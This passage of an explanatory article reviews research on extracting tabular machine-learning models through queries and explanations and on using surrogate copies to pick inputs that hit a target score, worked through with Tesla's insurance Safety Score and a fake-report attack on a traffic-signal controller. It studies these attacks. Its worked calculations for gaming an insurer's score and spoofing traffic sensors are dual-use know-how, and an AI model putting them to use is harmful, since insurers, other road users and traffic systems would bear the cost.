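The researchers gave two older attacks, which train surrogates on counterfactuals, 3,000 queries each. The resulting copies agreed with the forests on 98 to 100% of test inputs, though 3,000 was a generous allowance, not the minimum they needed. Khouna and colleagues attribute their own attack's low query counts to redundancy, since a forest with thousands of nodes often makes the same decisions as a much smaller tree. The data probably helped too, because COMPAS has only five features here, none of them continuous, which leaves few places to split. On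 the data sets with the most features, their attack's advantage over path-finding narrowed for large single trees.

The assumption about counterfactuals is the main obstacle to using the attack in practice. The service must return the nearest counterfactual, not just a close one, and must find it inside any box the attacker specifies. In the experiments, an optimisation program with full access to the model supplied these answers. Magara and colleagues consider such a service rare. An insurance app might tell a driver what would have earned the discount, but it would start from that driver's own record, and there would be no reason for it to let the driver specify a box.

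### CUTPURSE and the value of an explanation

Some services return simpler explanations, which seem likely to help someone copy the model. Magara and colleagues tested which parts of an explanation help. They started from Autolycus, an earlier attack that uses two popular explanation methods, SHAP and LIME. SHAP gives each feature a share of the credit for a prediction. LIME fits a simple model around one input and reports a weight for each feature, along with the bin that the feature's value falls into. Autolycus changes the features that the explanation ranks highest and queries the model with the changed inputs.

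The tests covered six public data sets (on crops, handwritten digits, breast tumours, incomes, nursery applications and mushrooms) and five types of target model (logistic regression, naive Bayes, nearest neighbours, decision trees and random forests). For each of the 30 combinations, the researchers retrained the target on ten different splits of the data. The attacker could make 1,000 queries, or 100 for the small tumour data set.

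Magara and colleagues found that choosing the top-ranked features instead of random ones did not improve fidelity on average. Fidelity was 0.16 percentage points lower with SHAP rankings and 0.64 points lower with LIME rankings, and both differences were well within the uncertainty. Rankings raised fidelity in some cases, by almost 10 points for a decision tree on the mushroom data, and lowered it in others by as much as 15. The researchers found no rule to predict when rankings would help. They used rankings only to choose features, though, and an attacker might gain more from the actual sizes of the SHAP values.

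By default, LIME divides each continuous feature into bins at its quartiles, the three values that split a set of background data into four equal parts. An attack that placed its queries just outside these bin edges averaged 6.7 points higher fidelity than one that moved each feature one unit from its current value. For logistic regression on the crop data, the gain was 41 points. A one-unit step probably achieves little when a feature has a wide range, while a step past a quartile moves the query to a different part of that range.

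But quartiles depend only on the data, so an attacker with similar data can calculate them. Magara and colleagues checked this on the 12 combinations where bin edges had clearly helped, and edges calculated from the attacker's own data worked just as well. On the crop data, a single example of each crop was enough. The gain for logistic regression was 40.7 points with the attacker's edges and 40.9 with the service's.

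The substitution worked less well when the attacker's data left out most of the classes. When the attacker had examples of only 6 of the 17 crops, or 4 of the 10 digits, the service's edges were 5.4 points better than the attacker's own, which were still about 20 points better than none. A driver with records of only quiet commutes might have a similar problem, since the quartiles of those commutes are a poor guide to how other people drive.

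CUTPURSE, the attack developed from these tests, uses no explanations. It combines the attacker's own bin edges with the coverage and bisection methods described above. Across the 30 combinations, its average fidelity was 80.1%, compared with 76.3% for Autolycus with full explanations and 69.6% for Autolycus without bin edges. It did best on the four data sets with continuous features, where it beat Autolycus without bin edges by 16.3 points. On the two data sets with only categorical features, it was slightly worse than Autolycus with full explanations. Some targets were hard to copy with any of the attacks. For decision trees on the digits data, CUTPURSE reached only 49.6% fidelity.

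Most of Tesla's features are percentages, so a driving score is closer to the favourable cases. But a month of daily scores gives a driver only about 30 queries, and the driver can't freely choose the inputs. Even with 100 queries, CUTPURSE could do worse than the simpler attacks, because it used up to 40 of them on bisection and 15 on coverage before it began its main search.

### Copying without real data

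Unlike CUTPURSE, which starts from at least one real input per class, TabKD starts without any. Pereira and colleagues present TabKD as a way to distil a model whose training data is confidential, but an attacker could also use it because it needs only the model's outputs.

TabKD trains a second network, the generator, to produce queries. It first adjusts the eight bins for each feature so that the target's predictions are similar within a bin and different between bins. It then rewards the generator for covering pairs of bins evenly and for finding inputs where the surrogate and the target disagree. Training alternates between fitting the surrogate to the target's answers on these inputs and updating the generator to find new ones.

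Pereira and colleagues compared TabKD with five other attacks on four data sets and four types of target. TabKD had the highest agreement with the target in 14 of the 16 combinations. One of its rivals was TabExtractor, which Jin, Yin and Tang published in 2025. TabExtractor also works without real data, but its generator looks for inputs about which the target is uncertain and makes no attempt to cover combinations. The averages over the four data sets were:

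| Target | TabKD agreement | TabExtractor agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network | 95.0% | 85.6% |
| XGBoost (gradient boosting) | 87.3% | 79.4% |
| Random forest | 88.6% | 76.3% |
| TabTransformer (a network for tables) | 87.2% | 82.4% |

The surrogate was always a small neural network, which may be why it copied the ordinary neural network best.

These numbers are best read with caution. Jin and colleagues released no code, so Pereira and colleagues wrote their own version of TabExtractor from the published description. They gave each competing method 9,600 queries but don't state how many TabKD used. TabKD trains for 630 steps with batches of 128 inputs, which would come to about 80,000 queries if every step sent a new batch to the target. Some of its advantage may therefore come from using more queries. In the income and credit-default data sets, about three quarters of the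 people belong to one class, so a copy can agree with the target fairly often by always predicting that class.

The adjusted bins seem to matter. When Pereira and colleagues used eight equal bins instead, agreement with XGBoost on the income data fell from 81% to 42%. But 42% is worse than random guessing, which suggests that something went wrong in training, and equal bins did about as well as adjusted ones on the mushroom data.

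### What different explanations reveal

In *SoK* (2026), Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, who also created Autolycus, reviewed 13 studies of extraction with explanations and found that the danger depends heavily on what the explanation contains. CUTPURSE therefore doesn't show that explanations are harmless.

A gradient reveals the most, because it gives the rate at which the score changes with each feature. For a linear model, one gradient contains all the weights. In a study by Milli and colleagues, which Oksuz and colleagues review, a copy of an image classifier reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, while reaching the same accuracy took 1,000 queries that returned only labels.

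The Safety Score shows why. On a clean day, the slope for hard braking is −4.337 points per percentage point. On a day with 1% hard braking and nothing else, it is −5.460. The second slope is 1.259 times the first, which is the published factor for hard braking. The logarithm of this factor is 0.2303, and dividing 4.337 by that gives the multiplier B, 18.83. Dividing the other six slopes on the clean day by B gives the logarithms of the other six factors. So two queries with gradients recover everything that required nine queries with scores alone.

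Each counterfactual gives the attacker a point on the boundary between two outputs, which they would otherwise have to find by bisection. For a driver with 2% hard braking, the answer "1.85% would have earned the discount" replaces about eight queries. Aïvodji and colleagues trained copies on counterfactuals and reached about 93% fidelity on the income data with 1,000 queries, when the attacker knew only how each feature was distributed. Copying is even easier when a service offers several different counterfactuals to give people a choice of what to change.

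Khouna and colleagues found that ordinary surrogates usually learned more from rough counterfactuals than from the nearest possible ones, perhaps because the rough ones were more varied. Only their own attack needed the nearest ones, because it relies on no closer counterfactual existing.

A ranking of features gives the least information. For the ordinary day in the first section, it would list hard braking first, then speeding, unsafe following and aggressive turning. The driver would know which habit lowered the score most, but not by how many points or how much improvement would be enough to reach a chosen score.

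Oksuz and colleagues also point out that researchers have to run the same attack with and without an explanation, changing nothing else, to measure what the explanation adds. Many studies fail to do this. They add that researchers should say what they count as a query, because the service may run the model many times to produce one explanation.

### From labels to a numerical score

Almost all of these experiments used classifiers, and researchers measured a copy's fidelity by how often it chose the same class as the original. A driver with a target score needs a copy that predicts the score itself accurately. A copy can match the original's "low risk" label for 95% of drivers and still get most of their scores wrong by several points, so the published fidelity figures can't be converted into errors in points.

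The general methods still work when the model returns a numeric score instead of a label. An attacker can fit a surrogate to scores as easily as to labels, and can look for inputs where several surrogates predict different scores. Coverage doesn't depend on the type of output.

An attacker who sees numeric scores can search faster than by bisection, because each score shows how far away the target is as well as which side it is on. The clean day scores 100, and the day with 4% hard braking and 10% speeding scores 48.9. To find a day that scores 90, the attacker can draw a straight line through these two scores, try the point where it crosses 90, and repeat with the latest two results. The fourth such query scores 90.006. Eight rounds of bisection, with only a yes or no each time, narrow the search to between two days that score 90.02 and 89.87.

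The low query counts for forests are the result least likely to hold when the model outputs a score instead of a class. In a forest that outputs a class, most splits in most trees make no difference to the final vote, and this redundancy allowed Khouna and colleagues to copy thousands of nodes with fewer than 150 queries. In a forest that outputs an average, almost every split changes the score a little, so an exact copy has to include nearly all of them. The Tree Reconstruction Attack would still work in principle, but it would have many more boxes to examine. An attacker who cares only about the discount can avoid most of that work by copying only whether the score is at least 90.

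## Using the copy to choose inputs that reach a specified score

The copy predicts the score for a given day of driving, but a driver who wants the discount has to start with a score of 90 and find a day that would earn it. Many days would, so the driver also needs a way to pick the easiest one.

### The problem to solve

Write x for the driver's current feature values, x′ for the changed ones, Ŝ for the copy's score and T for the target. The driver wants to

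minimise cost(x, x′), subject to |Ŝ(x′) − T| ≤ ε and x′ being feasible

where ε is a tolerance, such as half a point. If any score above the threshold will do, as with a discount, the first condition becomes Ŝ(x′) ≥ T.

The cost measures how hard the change is to make. A simple version multiplies the change in each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

cost = w₁|x₁ − x′₁| + w₂|x₂ − x′₂| + …

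The driver sets the weights by judging how much effort each change takes. Plain distance between the original and changed inputs is a poor guide to effort. Cutting hard braking by one percentage point may take weeks of practice, while cutting unsafe following by one point takes almost none. Most research on fooling models uses plain distance because an attacker who wants to escape notice has to stay close to the original input.

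Feasibility has several parts. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, sort the constraints on tabular data into four types, and all of them apply to driving:

- Some features are fixed. A night-shift nurse can't give up late-night driving, and nobody can change their age.
- Each feature has a range. A percentage can't fall below 0 or exceed 100.
- Each feature has a type. Forced disengagement is 0 or 1, so a search must not propose 0.4.
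- Some features constrain each other. In the researchers' loan data, an applicant can't have more open accounts than total accounts. If an insurer recorded distance, driving time and average speed, any two of them would determine the third.

Simonetto and colleagues use such rules in a search by turning each one into a penalty that is zero when the input obeys the rule and grows as the input gets further from obeying it. For the loan accounts, the penalty is max(0, open − total).

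An input can pass all these tests and still be hard to produce, because drivers don't set the features directly. The car calculates these percentages from their driving. For example, version 2.2 of Tesla's Safety Score counted a minute of driving between 3 and 4 am in full and a minute between 11 pm and midnight as 0.21 of a minute. Someone who worked late could therefore cut the late-night feature by 79%, without driving less, by driving home before midnight instead of after 3. Features can also move together, since a driver who leaves a bigger gap to the car ahead will probably brake hard less often.

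### From 80.7 to 90

Take a driver whose day includes 2% hard braking, 5% aggressive turning, 20% unsafe following, 3% late-night driving and 2% speeding. In Tesla's current formula, these contribute the following amounts to the sum Σ bᵢxᵢ:

0.461 + 0.039 + 0.038 + 0.089 + 0.078 = 0.704 (after rounding)

The sum is 0.704 and its exponential is 2.022, so the score is 118.828 − 18.828 × 2.022 = 80.7. A score of 90 requires a sum of no more than 0.426, so the driver has to reduce it by 0.278. Each percentage point of hard braking adds 0.2303 to the sum. To reach 90 through braking alone, the driver has to cut hard braking by 0.278 / 0.2303 = 1.21 percentage points, from 2% to 0.79%.

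Many other days give the same score, to within a tenth of a point:

| Change | Hard braking | Turning | Following | Late night | Speeding | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2% | 5% | 20% | 3% | 2% | 80.7 |
| Brake less hard | 0.79% | 5% | 20% | 3% | 2% | 90.0 |
| Stop speeding, brake less hard | 1.13% | 5% | 20% | 3% | 0% | 90.0 |
| Stop speeding and late-night driving, brake less hard | 1.51% | 5% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 90.0 |
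| Cut all five by 40% | 1.2% | 3% | 12% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 90.1 |
| Stop everything except some hard braking | 1.84% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90.1 |
| Stop everything except hard braking, left as it was | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 89.0 |

The last row shows that this driver can't reach 90 without braking more gently. Reaching 90 requires a reduction of 0.278, and the other four habits contribute only 0.244 in total.

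The weights, which measure how hard it is to reduce each feature by a percentage point, determine which of these days takes the least effort. Because the formula reduces to a sum, the driver can find the best plan by dividing each b by its weight, reducing the feature with the largest result until it reaches zero or the target is met, and then moving on to the next. If all the weights are equal, the driver should change only hard braking. If hard braking has a weight of 10 and every other feature has a weight of 1, the best plan is to stop speeding, stop driving late at night and cut hard braking to just under 1.52%, for a weighted total of 2 + 3 + 4.8 = 9.8. Changing the braking alone would give a total of 12.1. The driver should reduce speeding before hard braking whenever the weight for hard braking is more than 5.9 times the weight for speeding. For late-night driving, the ratio is 7.8.

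The formula treats all these days as about equally risky, whether or not they are.

### Gradients and projection for smooth copies

A neural network doesn't reduce to a sum like this, so the usual method computes its gradient, which gives the change in the score for a small change in each feature. It then adjusts the features in the direction that moves the score toward the target. If the new input is outside the feasible set, a projection moves it to the nearest feasible point. When the only constraints are ranges for each feature, this means clipping each value to its range, so a speeding value of −0.3% becomes 0.

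The driver above can use the slope for hard braking to estimate how much to reduce it. At 2%, the score rises by 8.77 points for each percentage point removed. The driver needs 9.25 more points, and dividing by the slope gives a cut of 1.05 percentage points, to 0.945%. The score there is only 88.96, because the curve gets flatter as the driving improves. Repeating the calculation with the slope at the new point, 6.88, gives 0.794% and a score of 89.98. A third step gives 0.792%.

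If braking is fixed at 2%, the same method lowers the other four features until the projection holds them all at zero. The score is then 89.0 and no feasible step can raise it, so the target is unreachable.

Simonetto and colleagues add the rest of the constraints to this method. They subtract the penalties from the quantity that the search increases, so the gradient also points away from constraint violations. They set the gradient to zero for features that the attacker can't change. After every step, they round whole-number features and recalculate any feature that is calculated from others.

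Gradients are less reliable at or above a cap. Under version 2.2's cap on hard braking, a driver at 8% would find a slope of zero and might conclude that hard braking has no effect on the score. At the cap, 5.2%, there are two slopes, one for braking more and one for braking less. *Data poisoning attacks on traffic state estimation and prediction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses a similar problem in a different attack, which corrupts the data that a traffic model learns from. The solutions there often change continuously with the data but have no single slope, so the paper uses one-sided slopes.

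### Searching trees

Gradients don't work on a tree, because its output changes only in jumps. On the tree that imitated Tesla's curve, a driver with 2.4% hard braking scores 85.34, and the score stays there until hard braking falls below 2%, when it jumps to 92.23. No amount of hard braking gives a score within half a point of 90, so "at least 90" is a better target for a tree.

Searching a single tree is quick. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, so the driver lists the leaves with acceptable scores, finds the feasible point in each box that is easiest to reach, and picks the easiest of these. The chosen point is usually just across a split. A forest has far too many overlapping boxes to list, so the usual methods are an optimisation program, like the one that produced Khouna and colleagues' counterfactuals, or a genetic search.

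A genetic search keeps a population of candidate inputs, mixes and alters them to create new ones, and retains the best. The one that Simonetto and colleagues use, called MOEVA, judges each candidate on the model's output, its distance from the starting input and how badly it breaks the constraints. It needs no gradients, so it can also run on trees, although the researchers tested it on neural networks. They ran it for 100 generations with 100 new candidates in each, or 10,000 calls to the model for one starting input. A driver who gets 30 final scores a month could never run this on the real predictor. On a copy, it costs only computing time. (A driver who already knows the formula, as with Tesla's, can skip the copy.)

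### How well these searches work on tabular models

Simonetto and colleagues combined the two approaches into an attack called CAA. It tries two gradient methods first and runs MOEVA only on the cases where they fail. The researchers tested it on three neural networks designed for tables, using data on phishing links, loan applications and botnet traffic. They counted an attack as successful only if the altered input obeyed every constraint and stayed within a fixed distance of the original. The figures show how often each network still gave the right answer on the attacked cases, before and after CAA:

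| Data | RLN | TabTransformer | VIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing | 94% → 12% | 94% → 9% | 93% → 49% |
| Loans | 68% → 0.1% | 71% → 14% | 67% → 7% |
| Botnet | 98% → 94% | 95% → 95% | 95% → 41% |

The botnet data has 360 constraints between features, against 10 for the loans. Neither gradient method succeeded on it, so every success came from MOEVA. But VIME was still easy to attack, so having many constraints doesn't protect every model. Where the gradient methods did work, they saved a lot of time. On the RLN network for loans, CAA took about a tenth as long as MOEVA alone.

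The attacker in this test had full access to the network, just as someone searching their own copy has full access to that copy. The attacker's task was easier than the driver's in one respect, because any score that flipped a yes-or-no decision was enough.

In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) introduce AURORA, an open-source tool that runs several attacks on a tabular model and discounts unrealistic successes. They tried it on a gradient-boosted tree model that detects network intrusions with 99.7% accuracy from four features, two numerical and two categorical. From a sample of 1,000 connections, they took the 737 that weren't in the harmless class and tried to make the model classify them as harmless.

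| Attack | Success without constraints | Success with constraints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A2PM | not applicable | 84.5% |
| HopSkipJump | 100% | 48.3% |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 12.2% |

The 100% success rates are meaningless because they count impossible inputs as successes. For example, the data records the state of a connection as a row of columns, with a 1 for the actual state and 0 for the rest, but one unconstrained attack put values as high as 247,739 in those columns. AURORA gives full credit to changes within a threshold distance, based on typical values in the data, and progressively less to larger ones. After this adjustment, the rates fell to 0.14%.

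A2PM, which builds its changes from the allowed values and the distribution of the data, did best and was the fastest. It took 0.16 seconds, while the other two constrained attacks took between 2.7 and 6.4 minutes. Those two searched without constraints and corrected the result at the end, which may have undone many of their successes. Silva and colleagues suggest enforcing the constraints at every step instead. A driver's search should do the same, since rounding or clipping a finished answer can easily move its score back below 90.

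AURORA also scores the model's overall robustness out of 100. The score was 65 when averaged over all the constrained attacks, but 13 against the best attack for each goal. With the unconstrained attacks, the two scores were 83 and 73, so an evaluator who used only unconstrained attacks would have thought the model much more robust than it was. The attacks queried the model directly, without a copy. The researchers left constraints between features for future work.

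### When the real score misses the target

An input chosen on the copy still has to work on the real predictor. How far it can miss follows from the triangle inequality:

|S(x′) − T| ≤ |Ŝ(x′) − T| + |S(x′) − Ŝ(x′)|

The difference between the real score and the target is at most the difference between the copy's score and the target, plus the copy's error at the chosen input. The search can make the first difference arbitrarily small, so nearly all the risk of missing the target comes from the copy's error.

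The copy's average error over many days can be a bad estimate of its error at the chosen inputs. The straight-line copy of the Safety Score was off by only 0.17 points on average, but it is 1.4 points too high at the point where it predicts exactly 90.

A search also tends to pick inputs that the copy scores too high. Suppose a copy is one point too high on a random half of all inputs and one point too low on the other half, so its errors average zero. A driver using this copy lowers hard braking in tiny steps and stops at the first input that the copy scores at 90 or more. Once the real score passes 89, any input with an error of +1 meets the target, and the search soon reaches one. It therefore stops at an input with an error of +1 and a real score of about 89. The more candidates a search tries, the more chances it has to find such an error. Aiming a little above 90 helps, and so does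 training several copies and accepting only an input that all of them score at 90 or more.

A copy can match the real score on every day the driver has recorded and still lead to useless advice. Suppose that for this driver unsafe following has always been exactly ten times hard braking, as it is on the example day (20% and 2%). The driver can't tell from the scores which of the two habits matters. One copy that fits the scores perfectly gives hard braking no weight and unsafe following a weight of 0.0249 per percentage point, thirteen times its real weight. This copy predicts that cutting unsafe following from 20% to 8.8% would raise the score from 80.7 to 90, but the real score would rise only to 81.5.

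So the copy has to get the effects of input changes right, as well as the scores. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) cites a definition of transferability with three components: how well the gradients of the two models line up, how steep the target's gradients are, and how much the surface that the attacker searches varies. In the example, the two models agree on every recorded day, but their gradients point in almost unrelated directions.

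### Transfer in traffic and driving models

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Network-wide Multi-step Traffic State Prediction Models*, Poudel and Li (2021) queried models that forecast traffic, built a copy from the outputs, and used the copy to alter the models' inputs. This is probably the closest published experiment to copying a driving-risk predictor to reach a chosen score, though the models predict traffic volume, not crashes. Each model took twelve hours of readings from 150 road sensors in Los Angeles and forecast the next twelve hours.

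The researchers submitted 9,157 inputs to each model and trained a neural network on the answers. They then used the network's gradients to alter 2,616 inputs, kept the altered values within the range of the real data to rule out impossibilities such as negative traffic, and gave them to the original model. Their simplest method, a single step along the sign of the gradient, had the largest effect:

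| Model attacked | Error before | Error after | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DCRNN (neural network) | 770 | 1,186 | 54% |
| GCGRNN (neural network) | 530 | 670 | 26% |
| Linear regression | 1,870 | 1,917 | 2.5% |
| Historical average | 935 | 935 | 0% |

Poudel and Li conclude that the two traditional models are more robust, but linear regression would be no safer than GCGRNN against a driver trying to reach a target score. Such a driver cares about whether the output moves, and the attack moved linear regression's forecasts about as far as GCGRNN's. Linear regression's error hardly rose because its forecasts were already so poor that moving them made little difference to their accuracy.

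The historical average really was immune to changes in the latest readings, because it ignores them and forecasts Monday's traffic from previous Mondays. The copy couldn't learn to do this because its inputs didn't include the day of the week. A copy of an insurer's score could fail in the same way if the score depended on something the driver didn't know about, such as the accident record of the roads they use.

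The experiment also differs from a real case because the targets were research models that accepted any input, and the attacker could alter readings from the whole network. The attacker only had to make the forecasts worse, which is easier than producing a chosen value.

Evidence on transfer between separately built models is mixed. Cox and Bunzel describe transfer as generally high for neural networks, based mostly on earlier work with images, and expect it to be higher between similar models. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) tested driving planners, which turn camera images into a path for the car. They computed a disturbance to the images on one planner and applied it unchanged to three others. They found very little transfer, and describe it as near zero between planners with different architectures.

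Disturbances transferred slightly better between related planners. A disturbance computed on GTRS-DP lowered GTRS-Dense's driving score, which ranges from 0 to 1, by 0.086, compared with 0.29 for one computed on GTRS-Dense itself. A disturbance computed on GTRS-Dense lowered GTRS-DP's score by 0.067, compared with 0.78 for one computed on GTRS-DP itself. Bouzidi and colleagues attribute the partial transfer to shared image-processing components, and the failures elsewhere to differences in image resolution and in how the planners generate a path.

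None of these planners was a copy of another. A surrogate trained on the target's outputs should do better, and two models have far fewer ways to differ unexpectedly when the input is seven percentages rather than millions of pixels. Still, two models can perform the same task well and respond quite differently to the same change in input. Choosing the right type of surrogate may not solve this, because Simonetto and colleagues found no network design that was reliably the best surrogate for attacks.

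### Choosing, checking and refitting

To reduce transfer error, the attacker finds the best input on the copy, gets its real score from the predictor, adds the pair to the training data and retrains the copy. If the real score missed the target, the attacker searches the new copy and repeats the process. Each round adds an example from the region being searched, so the copy becomes more accurate around the target even if it stays poor elsewhere. Adding the real score of an input that the copy had overrated also keeps the search from choosing that input again.

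For the driver whose copy gave unsafe following too much weight, one failed attempt is enough to correct it. The copy predicted 90 for a day with 8.8% unsafe following, but the real score was 81.5. Working backwards through the formula shows that cutting unsafe following by 11.2 percentage points lowered the sum by only 0.021, so its real weight is 0.0019. The earlier days had already shown that this weight plus a tenth of the weight for hard braking is 0.0249, though even a hundred more ordinary commutes would not have revealed the mistake. The weight for hard braking is therefore 0.230. Searching again with the corrected weights gives a target of 0.79% hard braking, and the real score at that level is 90.

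Checking is harder on the road than through an interface, because a driver can't reproduce the suggested day exactly. Suppose the car spends 200 seconds slowing at more than 0.1 g. If the search suggests 0.79% hard braking, only 1.6 of those seconds can be hard braking. One extra second, perhaps because a child runs into the road, raises the figure to 1.29% and lowers the score to 86.5. The driver should therefore refit the copy with the percentages the car recorded, not the planned ones.

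Tesla's averaging over 30 days reduces the effect of such chance variations but doesn't eliminate it. If half of the driver's days have 0.29% hard braking and half have 1.29%, the average is the planned 0.79%. The daily scores are 93.1 and 86.5, which average 89.8 if the mileage is equal. Bad days lower the score by more than good days raise it, so a driver whose braking varies from day to day has to aim above 90 to get 90.

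### When the formula has changed

A copy may also be accurate but out of date. Suppose the driver had copied version 2.2 of the Safety Score exactly. The example day scores 78.3 on that version, and raising the score to 90 through braking alone requires cutting hard braking to 0.54%. The same input scores about 91.6 on version 3.0. This comparison assumes that both versions measure the features the same way, which isn't quite true, because Tesla changed the hourly weights for late-night driving in version 3.0.

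Here the mistake only makes the driver try harder than necessary. But a driver still on version 2.2 who made the reverse mistake and used a copy of version 3.0 would cut hard braking to 0.79%, score 88.2 and lose the discount.

An attacker can check whether the formula has changed by testing the copy on a recent day that scored below 100. A day with zero on every factor scores 100 on both versions, but the example day's scores differ by 2.4 points. Tesla's customers can find out more easily, because the company says it notifies insured drivers about two months before the renewal at which they move to a new version, and the app shows which version applies. An insurer that keeps its formula secret might do neither, and its customers would notice a change only when the scores stopped matching the copy.

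## How much the attacker must know, and when a copy adds anything

The driver who corrected a faulty copy after one failed attempt could see every percentage in Tesla's app, knew the form of the formula, and received exact scores. Most insurers' customers have less information for building a copy, and some don't need one.

### What an attacker may lack

In their review of model stealing, Oliynyk and colleagues describe attackers by what they know about the target's training data, outputs and architecture, and by how many queries they can make. For a driving score, it also matters whether the attacker knows how the features are defined and can vary them freely, and whether the model stays the same.

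A wrong feature definition can ruin a copy even if the driver measures everything carefully. Tesla's hard-braking percentage is a share of the time spent slowing at more than 0.1 g. Suppose a driver calculates it as a share of all driving time instead. In an hour of city driving with 200 seconds of slowing and 4 seconds of hard braking, the driver's figure is 0.11% and Tesla's is 2%. In an hour on the motorway with 50 seconds of slowing and 1 second of hard braking, the driver's figure drops to 0.03%, but Tesla's is still 2%.

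The attacker may also not know which features the predictor uses. *Analysing competitor tariffs with machine learning* (2015), by the actuarial consultancy Milliman, explains that insurers struggle to work out a rival's car-insurance formula because they often don't know which variables it uses, how it groups ages or car models, or whether it includes outside data such as creditworthiness. Milliman says that finding the exact formula is virtually impossible in many cases.

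Without typical data, an attacker may query the wrong kinds of input. Tasumi and colleagues tried to copy a diabetes model using only statistics from published research. They found means and variances for five of the eight features, and only for patients with diabetes. The copy's accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower than with proper statistics, and its fidelity about 30 points lower, mainly because it misjudged people without the disease. A driver who relied on statistics from crash reports might likewise get a copy that misjudges driving that doesn't end in a crash.

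An attacker who doesn't know the model's form can't solve for its parameters, and may need thousands of queries instead of nine. Finer details of the architecture seem to matter much less. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, trained 180 copies of each of three image classifiers, using between 1,000 and 45,000 queries per copy. They recommend choosing an architecture that suits the attacker's data, without trying to match the target's. In the earlier research they reviewed, every study that compared probabilities with labels alone found that probabilities produced better copies.

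Varying one input at a time made the Safety Score easy to recover, but it can be less useful for training a copy. *Recursive Model Improvement via Active Learning in Non-Life Pricing* (Fischer, 2026) simulated an insurer copying a rival's prices. A tree model trained on data from about 53,500 real policies stood in for the rival's pricing, and the copy received 5,000 quotes a week for ten weeks. Copies trained mostly on real customer profiles, in which everything varies at once, outperformed copies trained on sweeps that changed one feature and held the rest fixed, which revealed little about how features interact. The study is a personal project, and its test profiles also came from real customers, which favoured the copies trained on real profiles. One driver's commutes also vary in several ways at once, but over a much narrower range than a whole market of customers.

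If the model changes, some old observations become wrong. Fischer simulated a 20% surcharge for young drivers and found that keeping all the old quotes could give a lower overall error than starting again, because most of them were still correct.

Out-of-date knowledge can hurt the insurer too. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) analyses people who can't see the current classifier, so they adapt to a weighted average of past ones. In one of its theoretical results, hiding the classifier multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is between 0 and 1 and measures how long people remember old versions. With γ = 0.9, the decision-maker makes ten times as many mistakes.

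### Three premises

The argument that a surrogate makes a predictor easier to manipulate rests on three premises:

1. The attacker doesn't already know which way each feature moves the score.
2. Trying inputs on the real predictor is scarcer or riskier than trying them on a copy.
3. The copy is accurate at the inputs where the search ends.

All three can be false. A recent experiment on traffic lights is a good test of whether the attacker needs a copy to find the right direction.

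### Fake reports at a traffic signal

In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) attacked a controller that had learned to time traffic lights, using a simulation of a real junction in Cologne. Every 10 seconds, the controller decides which traffic gets a green light, based on the reported queue in each lane and how long the first vehicle in it has waited.

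The attacker sees this information for only one of the junction's four approaches, and also sees which lights are green. The attacker can exaggerate the queues on that approach, up to a fixed number of vehicles per lane, but can't alter any other report.

The researchers trained a surrogate to predict the controller's decisions from what this attacker could see. It agreed with the controller 79% of the time, compared with 99% for a surrogate that saw all four approaches. They then used the surrogate to choose false reports and compared the results with two methods that needed no surrogate. One always reported the longest queue allowed, and the other exaggerated at random. With a limit of ten extra vehicles per lane, the average waits in seconds were:

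| Attack | All traffic | Attacker's approach | Other approaches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.3 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Random exaggeration | 9.8 | 1.1 | 9.2 |
| Surrogate | 15.4 | 1.7 | 14.8 |
| Maximum exaggeration | 17.5 | 2.1 | 18.3 |

(The figures for all traffic include vehicles elsewhere in the simulated network, so they aren't averages of the other two columns.)

A much better copy made little difference to the average wait. An attacker using the surrogate that saw all four approaches raised it to 16.7 seconds. In a separate comparison, the average wait was 17.0 seconds when the attacker had the controller's own parameters and 16.4 seconds when the attacker used the surrogate. Only an attack that ignored the limits on what the attacker could report caused a much longer average wait, 56 seconds.

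Saleh and colleagues explain that the attacker's only useful move is to report a longer queue, which attracts more green time. The attacker already knows to do this, and the maximum rule raises the reported number as far as it will go. They conclude that the attacker didn't need the surrogate to do the damage. In their view, the surrogate let the attacker choose between delaying traffic in general and winning more green time for one approach. The surrogate attack also altered the reports for only 77% of decisions, while the maximum rule altered them for every decision.

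The evidence for this control is weaker than the evidence about damage. The paper doesn't directly compare the two aims, and random exaggeration produced the shortest wait on the attacker's own approach to the junction. The results also come from a single junction. The researchers report repeating the surrogate attack on five newly trained controllers, where the average wait rose from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, but they also list as a limitation that all results come from one controller.

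### When a driver already knows the direction

A driver who wants a Safety Score of 100 is in much the same position as the traffic-light attacker. Every factor in the formula lowers the score, so the best strategy, with or without a copy, is to reduce every bad habit to zero.

Insurers also tend to tell drivers what counts against them. *Can Telematics Improve Driving Style?* (2023) describes a policy that uses a phone app to score each trip as a weighted average of four sub-scores. One falls with phone use per kilometre, another with risky manoeuvres, and a third with time spent in risky surroundings. A driver who knows this can tell which changes would raise the score without copying the predictor.

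Increasing some features can raise the price in one range and lower it in another. In Fischer's simulated prices, the effect of the driver's age was highest from 18 to 25, fell by the late thirties and rose slightly again in old age. A powerful car raised the price most for young drivers, and this interaction disappeared by age 35. A 20-year-old choosing a car would therefore benefit more from knowing about the interaction than a 40-year-old would.

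An interaction is more useful to learn if it reverses the direction of a factor's effect. Suppose an insurer treated motorways as safer than city streets by day but more dangerous at night. A driver who worked late couldn't tell from a general description of the score whether to take the motorway home. Tesla's formula has no such reversals. Its factors interact, but the habits rank in the same order every day by their effect per percentage point, so a driver needs only that ranking to decide which percentage to reduce first.

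A copy also helps an attacker reach an exact target score with little effort. The example driver who scored 80.7 could reach 90 by cutting all five bad habits by 40%. But when hard braking has ten times the weight of the other habits, the total effort for that plan is 20, compared with 9.8 for the best plan found with the formula.

### Searching the real predictor

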